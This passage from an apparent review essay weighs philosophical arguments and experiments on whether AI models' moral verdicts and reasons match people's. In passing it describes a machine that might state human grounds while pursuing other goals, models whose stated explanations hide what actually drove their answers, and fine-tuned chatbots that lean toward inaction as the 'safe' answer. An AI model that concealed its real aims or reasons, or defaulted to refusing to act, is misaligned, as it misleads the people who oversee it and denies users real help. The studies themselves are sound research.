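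Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, as a possible problem for Bostrom's theory. Bostrom answers that such truths might exist, and might even motivate everyone who fully understands them, without refuting the orthogonality thesis. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, a machine could plan superbly but lack whatever ability people use to understand moral truths.

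This defends the thesis by defining "intelligence" narrowly. Human-level AI is a broader notion, and arguably includes understanding moral reasons. If it does, and if understanding moral reasons motivates one to act on them, then a machine that ignored them would not be fully human-level. Kantians therefore have a better case about human-level AI than about the planners Bostrom describes, but they need both assumptions, and Humeans reject the second.

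If the Kantians are right and a machine reasons its way to the moral truth, its judgements might become less like those of humans. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan notes that Kant sometimes seems to forbid lying even to save an innocent person from a murderer, which most people find unacceptable. If Kant was right about this, a perfectly rational machine would refuse to lie, and most people would condemn it. Sparrow points out that majorities have been wrong before, as they were about slavery. A machine that recognised that slavery was wrong would have disagreed with most people in a slave-owning society, and a researcher who scored it by its agreement with them would have given it a low score even though it was right.

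"Correct" and "human" are therefore different standards, and a sceptic's claim that a machine's moral judgements would not be human does not imply that they would be worse. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that was both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements. Such a machine might well disagree with people, and the disagreement alone would not show which side was mistaken. People would have to examine the machine's arguments, as they examine one another's.

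Arvan tries to combine the two standards. He argues that developers face a trilemma over the meaning of moral terms such as "harm" and "autonomy". If they define the terms strictly, the machine will apply them mechanically. He cites the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues a man from a car crash and leaves a child behind because the man's chance of survival is slightly higher. If developers leave the meanings flexible, the machine may find loopholes that justify terrible acts. If it learns the meanings from human behaviour, it will also learn human failings and may magnify them.

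Arvan thinks people escape the trilemma by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another over what moral terms should cover. The woman who broke her promise might imagine how she would feel if she had left the stranger on the pavement, and how her friend will react when she explains. She and her friend might later agree on what "I promise to be there" means. Arvan expects that AI could do this more reliably than people, because it has more processing power, and would make better choices "by our very own lights".

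If he is right, people would come to accept the machine's verdicts, even those they would not have reached alone. But imagining the friend's disappointment helps only someone who wants to avoid disappointing her. Arvan describes the human process as motivational as well as cognitive, and according to Bostrom's thesis, more processing power would not give a machine the motive.

Of these arguments, only the one about codes and practical wisdom implies that a machine's verdicts must differ from people's, so it is the only one that could be refuted by showing that the verdicts match.

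| Argument | Would the verdicts match? | Would the grounds match? | Would the machine be judging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality is not codifiable (Purves and colleagues; Groff and Symons) | Not in unusual cases | No, because it would miss what is particular to the case | No |
| Machines cannot act for the right reasons (Purves and colleagues; Semler) | They could | It could state the same grounds, but they would not move it | No, though Semler denies this only of existing systems |
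| Machines cannot be answerable (Sparrow) | They could | It could state the same grounds, but with no life behind them | No |
| Intelligence does not fix final goals (Bostrom) | They could, at least when people ask | It could state the same grounds while pursuing something else | The thesis leaves this open |
| Full rationality brings moral insight (Kantians) | Only where people are right | Only where people reason well | Yes |
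| AI could settle moral meanings better than people (Arvan) | Yes, once people had reflected | Largely, since it would reason as people do | Probably, if it shared the human motives |

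## Experiments comparing machine and human verdicts

If Groff and Symons are right about practical wisdom, machines' moral mistakes should occur mainly in unfamiliar cases. Researchers can check this by giving people and models the same cases, and have often done so. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of LLMs and found that most evaluations tested whether models match human judgements of carefully prepared scenarios.

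### Ratings and correlations

Delphi was an early attempt to teach a machine human verdicts directly, by training it on about 1.7 million moral judgements from ordinary people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi outperformed general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and handled complicated contexts, but picked up the biases and cultural limits of its data.

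General-purpose models did well without such specialised training. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 scenarios from psychological studies, ranging from yelling at a server to serious harm. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, and the correlation held across ages and genders.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For human ratings x and model ratings y, it is

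r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Suppose people rate four acts −4, −2, 2 and 4, and a model rates them −2, −1, 1 and 2. Both averages are zero, so r = 20 / √(40 × 10) = 1, a perfect correlation. Yet every one of the model's ratings is wrong, by 1.5 points on average, because the formula ignores any uniform stretching or squeezing of the scale.

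Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' moral ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The correlations were high, but in 52 of the situations the model's rating differed clearly from the human average. The models generally rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values.

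Averaging explains part of that last contrast. The mean of hundreds of answers is nearly always a fraction and seldom reaches the end of the scale, whereas one person uses few scores and may often choose the extremes. Still, a model that gives the same score to acts that people rate differently misses distinctions that people make.

A high correlation may also require very little ability to make moral distinctions. Schröder and colleagues list the average human ratings for 30 of Dillion's scenarios, nearly all of which are clearly good or clearly bad. Scoring every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would give a correlation of about 0.99 with those averages.

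A high correlation can also mislead when it rests on few cases. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models to judge the character of a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They compared the models' answers with those people had given in an earlier study. One small model's average ratings for these four choices correlated with the human averages at 0.92, but it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08), even though the contrast between them is central to the story.

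### Familiar scenarios with new meanings

Schröder and colleagues tested whether models respond to the meaning of a scenario or only to its familiar wording. They changed a few words in each of the 30 scenarios to alter its meaning greatly, and 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered versions. The four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more for the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 for the altered ones.

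In one original scenario, somebody cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". Changing "shame" to "shave" raised the average human rating from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rating only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, while GPT-4o-mini approved strongly of both. Across all 30 pairs of scenarios, people's ratings shifted by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Centaur's ratings shifted by 1.25, even though researchers had fine-tuned that model on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

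This is the pattern Groff and Symons would predict, but some of the altered scenarios were very odd. One person "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and another closed a lift door before an elderly mosquito could get in. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that people have no stable view of such cases for a model to match. They wrote 72 new scenarios that changed the meaning of old ones but still made sense, and had 727 Americans rate both sets. The correlations for the new scenarios ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 across four models, only slightly below the 0.97 to 0.98 for the originals.

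People also found Schröder's altered scenarios more confusing and disagreed about them more. Once Dillion and colleagues controlled for both, the models' extra error on those scenarios was no longer statistically significant. They acknowledge that this does not fully rule out a weakness in the models, since people may disagree most about cases that are hard in themselves. GPT-4o-mini also got the prisoners example wrong, even though that example is not confusing.

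The newer experiment therefore suggests that models can follow ordinary changes in meaning, at least in short scenarios. It also confirms that correlation is a poor way to rank models. GPT-5's ratings had the highest correlation with people's ratings, 0.97, but the smaller Qwen-3-32B's ratings were closer to them. Qwen's mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps, was 0.57, compared with 1.00 for GPT-5.

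### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the characters' age, sex and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

Because the scenarios combined these factors at random, researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. The strength of the preference for people over pets, for example, is

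P(spared | people) − P(spared | pets).

When respondents choose between people and pets, a value of 0.6 means they spare the people 80% of the time. A value of 0.9 means 95%, and a negative value means they spare the pets more often.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four LLMs on such dilemmas. Their choices broadly matched the human preferences for people over pets and for saving more lives, but were more uncompromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models, most of which judged at least 10,000 scenarios. Its approximate values for GPT-4 show how a model can favour the same outcomes as people, but much more strongly.

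| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Other models differed from people in other ways. GPT-4o had a weaker preference for saving the young than people did (0.2 against 0.5). Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers over pedestrians and the unfit over the fit. An update to Gemini 1.5 Flash turned a strong preference for passengers (−0.7) into an equally strong preference for pedestrians (0.7).

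The comparison probably exaggerates the models' rigidity, though, because the human figures average over a crowd, while each model is a single respondent. If 80 people out of 100 always saved the humans and 20 always saved the pets, the crowd's value would be 0.6, even though every person was completely rigid. GPT-4 may be no more rigid than many individuals. The reversed preferences are harder to attribute to the method of comparison.

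Larger models come closer to the human averages. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations of models, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). He treated the nine preferences of each model as a point in space and measured its distance D from the human point. Distance fell with size S roughly as

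D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to human verdicts, since 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the smaller ones. The formula is only a rough trend, because size explained only half of the variation between models and the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates.

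Researchers still disagree about how much any of these results depend on how the questions are asked. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, a 2025 re-examination of the Moral Machine test, found models so brittle and inconsistent that it concluded earlier findings about their moral judgements "cannot be upheld". That conclusion seems too sweeping for preferences that appear in nearly every model, such as saving more lives, but the paper gives good reason to distrust small differences between models.

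### A bias towards doing nothing

People tend to judge harm that they cause by acting more severely than the same harm caused by failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger form of this bias in LLMs.

In the first study of their preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung and colleagues compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When costs and benefits conflicted with moral rules, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. A second study with nearly 500 people replicated these results. It also found that most of the models, unlike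 people, tended to answer "no", so the researchers could change a model's decision by rephrasing the question, even when the physical action stayed the same.

They then compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns an LLM into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably came from the fine-tuning. This is plausible because developers train chatbots to avoid recommending harm, and refusing to act can look like the safe answer. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of 14 models. They found that models come to distinguish moral concerns such as care and loyalty while learning to predict text, and that later training changes these distinctions selectively. If fine-tuning causes the bias towards inaction, developers could presumably reduce that bias, so it would not show a limit on what machines can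 do.

More recent models still have this bias. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 pairs of scenarios in which the two versions reverse what happens if nobody acts. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it in pain on the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver tells him to, and the question is whether to tell him. In the second, the friend is about to put it down, and the question is whether to stop him. A driver who thinks the deer should die ought to answer yes and then no, while one who thinks it should live ought to answer no and then yes. Answering no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so the driver cannot be choosing by what happens to the deer.

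The 13 models did this in 6% to 55% of the pairs, including 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Grok 4.3 and 6% for GPT-4o. In each of the three families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model did it less often. They deliberately chose scenarios likely to provoke the bias and had no human comparison group, so the percentages do not show how often it would appear in ordinary use or whether people would do better.

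Inaction is always the "no" answer, so the design also cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". A model that said "no" to everything would appear to have the strongest possible omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern, answering "yes" to both versions in 23% of pairs and "no" to both in only 6%.

When Lee and colleagues asked eight models to think step by step before answering, the average rate of double refusals fell from 30% to 14%. Asking them to answer first and then argue for the opposite raised it to 40%. If a model's verdict on the deer depends this much on the prompt, a single figure for its agreement with people means little without the exact wording. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

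### Which humans a machine should match

The averages in these experiments conceal much human disagreement. In their original analysis of the Moral Machine, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) found three broad clusters of countries, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. A model that matched Brazilian opinion on this point would therefore not match Japanese opinion. The website's visitors were also volunteers, many of them young, male and university-educated, so even the global average does not represent the world's population.

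*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) describes an experiment that put Moral Machine dilemmas to several models in different languages. Each model's preferences varied with the language and sometimes differed greatly from human ones, so a model may not adopt the views of the person speaking to it. Language is also only a rough guide to moral outlook, since Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima may disagree about many moral questions.

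Several studies suggest that models lean towards Western views, as one would expect if most of their training text is in English. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other cultures.

Dillion and colleagues asked two models to predict average answers to 36 survey questions about family values in 32 countries. The correlations were 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3, far lower than for the American moral scenarios, although the questions and models were different. GPT-4.1 did best for the United States and badly for France and Denmark as well as Japan and Taiwan. Llama did best for India and South Africa.

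Even within one country, a model can match the average and agree with hardly anyone. Ruth and Tom, for example, would disagree about the broken promise if the woman had agreed to come at noon whatever happened. If half the population rated her act 3, as Ruth might, and half rated it −3, as Tom might, a model that answered 0 would match the average but be three points away from every person.

In general, if a model gives the rating m and people give ratings xᵢ with average x̄ and variance s², then

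(1/n) Σ(m − xᵢ)² = (m − x̄)² + s².

The model's average squared distance from individual people is the sum of two terms. The first is its squared distance from their average, which most of these experiments are meant to measure. The second is the disagreement among the people, which no single answer can reduce.

A rough calculation from Dillion and colleagues' American data suggests that, on scenarios like these, GPT-5's ratings differed from an American's slightly less than another American's would. The average squared difference between GPT-5's ratings and the human averages was 1.00. People's ratings typically had a standard deviation of about 1.35 points, or a variance of about 1.8. GPT-5's ratings therefore differed from an individual's by roughly √(1.00 + 1.8) ≈ 1.7 points, while those of two people picked at random would differ by about √(2 × 1.8) ≈ 1.9.

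This is strong evidence against the claim that no machine can give human verdicts, but the measure favours compromise answers. In the broken-promise case, the model that answers 0 is 3 points from everyone, while two random people differ by √18 ≈ 4.2 on the same measure. The model gets the smaller difference even though it agrees with nobody and half of those pairs of people agree completely.

Models can apparently describe a range of human opinion that their own answers do not show. When a model is asked the same question hundreds of times, its answers vary much less than those of hundreds of people. When Dillion and colleagues instead asked models to estimate the spread of human answers, or the share of people who would choose each one, the estimates were usually considerably closer to the real distribution.

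Predicting individuals' moral judgements is much harder. Wu and Dreher asked models to answer as imaginary people whose ages and other characteristics roughly matched those of the human samples, but these details hardly changed the ratings. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of neighbourhood of 16,000 real survey respondents. Its answers correlated with theirs at only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Much of the failure may be due to the limited information rather than the model, since a person who knew only those seven facts about someone would also struggle to predict their judgements.

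## Experiments comparing the reasons behind the verdicts

Two judges can give the same verdict for different reasons, as Ruth and Tom did over the broken promise. Most tests have compared only verdicts, but some researchers now also ask people and models for their reasons. Others change details of a case to see which ones affect the verdict, or look for moral concepts inside the model.

### Grounds chosen from a list

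Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had seven models and five people judge the same 500 short cases, with three of the people judging each case. The cases came from ETHICS, an older collection of moral test questions, and were divided into five sets of 100. One set was about whether an everyday action is morally wrong, another about whether an excuse is reasonable, and a third about whether somebody deserves what he expects. In the everyday set, a judge who called an action wrong also chose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and treating people with respect.

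The three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) gave the same verdict as the human majority in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. Pairs of people agreed 88.1% of the time, although matching a majority is somewhat easier than matching one person.

To compare the principles, Machidon and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap. If one judge ticks the set A and another ticks the set B, it is

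J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of principles that both ticked divided by the number that at least one of them ticked. Suppose a man promises not to read his sister's diary and then reads it. Ruth ticks promise-keeping and respect, while a model ticks respect and harm. They share one principle out of three, so J = 1/3 ≈ 0.33. If the model had ticked exactly what Ruth did, J would be 1.

In everyday cases, the overlap between people and models was 0.35 across all seven models, not just the three strongest. The overlap between people was only 0.42, also far below 88%. People who agree that an action is wrong often disagree about why, and a case may well involve several principles at once. The other comparisons of reasons show a similar gap. For excuses, judges also chose a main reason for their verdict, such as that the excuse was irrelevant.

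| Grounds compared | Between people | Between people and models | Among the three strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday cases (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main reason, excuses (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Main reason, deserving (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

In every row, agreement between people and models is 83% to 89% of the agreement among people alone. The gap is therefore much smaller than a comparison with perfect agreement would suggest.

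But the models also differed from people in consistent ways. The three strongest models chose respect more often than people did in everyday cases (25.7% of all ticks against 18.4%), and chose promise-keeping and truthfulness less often. In one of the excuse cases, someone says he does not have to pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models chose "morally wrong".

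This difference could affect other verdicts. If the driver had said he borrowed the car from his sister, a judge who objected only to the theft would no longer object, but one who thought the car's ownership irrelevant would still reject the excuse. However, another case suggests that part of the difference is only about labels. In that case, somebody says he need not walk the dog because he walked it yesterday. Several models again rejected the excuse as "morally wrong", although nobody had stolen anything. They may have been using that label for any bad excuse.

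Machidon and colleagues point out that they selected the cases by hand, used only one set of instructions, and relied on five judges who share a broadly Central European background. The small number of judges matters most. In one case, everyone who judged it thought a salesman deserved to have a customer advertise him because he had sold the customer a nice truck. The three strongest models disagreed, and a larger group of people might well have agreed with the models.

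### The motives of a whistleblower

Wu and Dreher compared the motives that people and models attributed to the person they were judging. For their story about a doctor who learns of a colleague's fraudulent billing, they used ratings from two samples of 125 and 742 people, who had scored the doctor's character and motives from 1 to 6. The motives were duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility, which included wanting to humiliate others. Each of the five models completed the same questionnaire 400 times for each version of the story.

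The models ranked the doctor's character much as people did, usually placing a doctor who reported the fraud to the hospital or a regulator above one who kept quiet. The table uses the smaller human sample and shows how the average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| Rating | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
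|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

People thought the doctor who reported the fraud was acting out of duty but was no keener to help anyone than the doctor who kept quiet. Every model rated the reporting doctor's wish to help higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility, mainly when the doctor went to a newspaper. They rated hostility at 2.06 for silence, 1.98 for telling the hospital and 3.68 for telling a newspaper, which GPT-4o rated at 1.76.

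The models judged the doctor's motives more charitably than people did, but neither group got a fact wrong, because the story does not explain why the doctor acted. People who saw more hostility in the doctor tended to rate the doctor's character lower, even after Wu and Dreher allowed for the other motives. This link was weaker in four of the five models. If the story had said that the doctor hated the colleague, those models might have lowered their opinion of the doctor less than people would, though the experiment did not test this.

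Wu and Dreher list several limits. They used a single story in English and did not register their analysis in advance. Each respondent rated motives and character together, so the ratings cannot show which influenced the other. Some models' scores bunched at the top of the scale. Gemini, for instance, gave full marks for duty every time the doctor told the hospital or the regulator. Wu and Dreher confine their findings to "the model versions and prompts tested". The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and none of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026.

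### Finding the relevant considerations

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that earlier researchers underestimated models because a model may be able to identify a consideration without mentioning it in its answer. They re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers wrote a checklist of the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the free-form answers of three leading models earned only 68% to 72% of the available marks. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write checklists, as the philosophers had, the models' checklists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had written.

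In a wider comparison of 11 models, points made only by the models outnumbered points made only by the philosophers by 2.26 to 1. The researchers also found that 44% of what the philosophers wrote broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting the checklists to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 percentage points on average.

This is good evidence that models know most of the considerations philosophers raise, but weaker evidence that they reason well with them. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points in its checklists but only 54.4% in its free-form answers. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89.0%, which is not much more, so the checklist task probably depends mostly on knowing familiar moral points. A longer checklist will also cover more of the philosophers' points than a short one. Zhu and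 Lazar themselves say that moral reasoning means organising the relevant considerations, not listing as many as possible.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports a similar difference between recognising values and using them. When models gave advice on real dilemmas, they often appealed to the same values as people but relied too heavily on a narrower set. Prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap.

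### What changes a verdict

A judge's grounds should also show in how verdicts respond to new facts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang's leader to save hostages. They spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into relatives. For each change they measured

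P(break the rule | altered case) − P(break the rule | original case).

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family tie raised this probability by 12.2 percentage points, the suffering by 10.5 and the consequences by 8.3. The survey was small, so the order of these three figures is uncertain. Most of the 22 models responded most strongly to the consequences.

A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond as they did when the dilemmas changed. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%. But when Sauter and Schirmer added consequences or suffering, the pattern of OpenHermes's shifts across dilemmas was closer to the human pattern than GPT-4o-mini's was.

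In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (April 2026), Saim and Jiang inserted phrases such as "Feeling joy" into descriptions of actions to indicate what the person acting felt, then asked seven models to rate how acceptable each action was. One test used groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For instance, a woman can reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she cheated on him. They added the same emotion to all four claims and checked whether the unreasonable pair now got the higher average rating.

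Llama 3.1 8B did worst, reversing the order in 20% of the groups when the emotion was negative. The more capable GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 3% or 4%, whether the emotion was positive or negative. These reversals look like mistakes, because the same emotion accompanied every claim in a group.

Smaller changes in the ratings may be reasonable. Remorse, for example, made actions more acceptable to the models, and people also tend to forgive those who are sorry. Saim and Jiang had four people rate 100 situations, each with positive, negative and no added emotion, and concluded that people do not share the models' general pattern. On average, the human ratings rose slightly with both positive and negative emotions. But the four people's ratings differed widely, and each person rated all three versions of every situation, which may have made the added words easy to spot and ignore.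 Sauter and Schirmer's survey does not contradict Saim and Jiang's result, since it described the victims' suffering, which is a reason to help them.

A change of verdict is harder to defend when something unrelated to the case causes it. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about, say, a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral questions. In cases with a clearly right answer, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. Mood explains only part of this effect, because unpleasant stories lowered that probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did. The tests covered four model families, using small models from three of them and GPT-4.1 from the fourth.

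Shaw and colleagues cite older experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Those experiments measured helpfulness rather than moral judgement, and critics dispute them.

The way somebody tells a story can also change a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as changed when the researchers asked again with no edits. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the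 four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

Most of this instability was in cases without an obvious culprit. Altering the text changed 54.0% of verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. People may also react badly to a man who insists that he did nothing wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared the models only with themselves, so their figures do not show whether models or people are less stable. Some other influences plainly have nothing to do with morality. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answer.

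### Whether the stated reason is the operative one

An LLM writes its answer one piece at a time, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it, though both may come from the same calculation inside the model. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of the verdicts changed.

Even when a model writes its explanation before its answer, the explanation may leave out what influenced that answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), whom Wu and Dreher cite, gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, some models gave moral justifications that did not fit the actions they chose.

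Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models built to reason at length, and changes to the instructions still altered 19.4% of their verdicts. When models rechecked their conclusions under all three sets of instructions, their verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. The rechecking probably did not cause the disagreement, since difficult cases are likely to produce both.

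People also give reasons that did not produce their verdicts. Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgement comes mainly from quick intuitions, and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. In one experiment, he and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception, and come to no harm. Most students said this was wrong and gave reasons such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out those reasons, many kept their verdict but admitted they could not explain it, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

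Later researchers replied that many participants did not believe the act would be harmless. If so, they did have a reason, even though the interviewer had told them to set it aside, and the experiment may exaggerate how often people judge without reasons. But disqualifying judges who misreport their own reasons would rule out a great many people. A model's unreliable explanations are a better argument for checking its reasons than for denying that it has any.

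### Moral concepts inside models

Researchers can examine a model's internal workings as it reads. At each layer of the network, the text produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Yu and colleagues collected short scenarios about five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and compared their activations. For care, they calculated

v = average activation for care scenarios − average activation for other scenarios.

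This gives a direction in the space of possible activations. If it represents care, other texts about care should lie further along it. Yu and colleagues checked this with Reddit posts that people had already labelled, and found the expected difference for all five concerns in all seven models that had only learnt to predict text. Some differences were slight, with a post about a given concern scoring higher than a comparison post only a little over 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

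They then changed activations while models were answering a questionnaire about moral values. If h is the current activation, they replaced it with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. Pushing a model towards a concern made it rate that concern as more important, and pushing it away had the opposite effect. The change was close to proportional in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. For some models, Yu and colleagues could also separate a concern into smaller components. In one Llama model, different components of care responded to physical suffering and emotional distress.

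These experiments are evidence that the moral words in a model's answers reflect its internal workings, since something inside the model corresponds to care and affects what it writes. But the fact that researchers can change the answers by manipulating it does not show what normally produces a particular verdict. Suppose a model reads about the woman who broke her promise and says she acted acceptably because a stranger was hurt. Researchers could test that explanation by suppressing the model's representation of his injury and checking whether the verdict changed.

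### Tests of moral competence

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities propose tests for whether a model responds to the right considerations. They recommend adversarial tests, designed to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence of competence. Training data probably includes the standard moral puzzles and commentary on them, so some questions must be new. UAB Reporter mentions an example in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother, a case where hardly any existing text would indicate which answer people expect.

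Each question should also come in many versions. Testers would change some details that matter morally, such as the surprise party in May's example, and some that do not, such as the day of the week. They would also vary the wording and format, because researchers have found that some models give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. This method does not rely on the model's own account of its reasons. A model that passed would meet the less demanding philosophical standard for acting on a reason, which requires only that the reason control what the model does.

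Testers would still have to decide which details matter, and cultures disagree about that. Haas and colleagues suggest that an international effort may have to develop separate tests for different cultures.

Kilov and colleagues had already tried part of this approach in 2025, comparing six models with professional philosophers and with people who had no special training in ethics. On standard scenarios, the models generally reasoned better than the untrained people. On new scenarios that the researchers wrote to surround the morally important facts with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than the untrained people. Groff and Symons would expect a similar weakness in unfamiliar cases. This result is the one most worth repeating with the models of late 2026, because the irrelevant details that Shaw and colleagues added mostly confused small models.

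## How people rate and use machine moral advice

Someone who asks a chatbot whether she owes her sister an apology reads the answer and decides whether to trust it. She cannot compare the chatbot's judgements with those of hundreds of other people or examine its internal activations. Researchers have mostly studied such decisions by hiding the answer's source, as in Turing's imitation game.

### The moral Turing test

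Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described a moral version of Turing's imitation game in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). An interrogator discusses morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot identify it more often than chance. Nobody has to decide first which moral theory is true, so a Kantian and a utilitarian could accept the same result.

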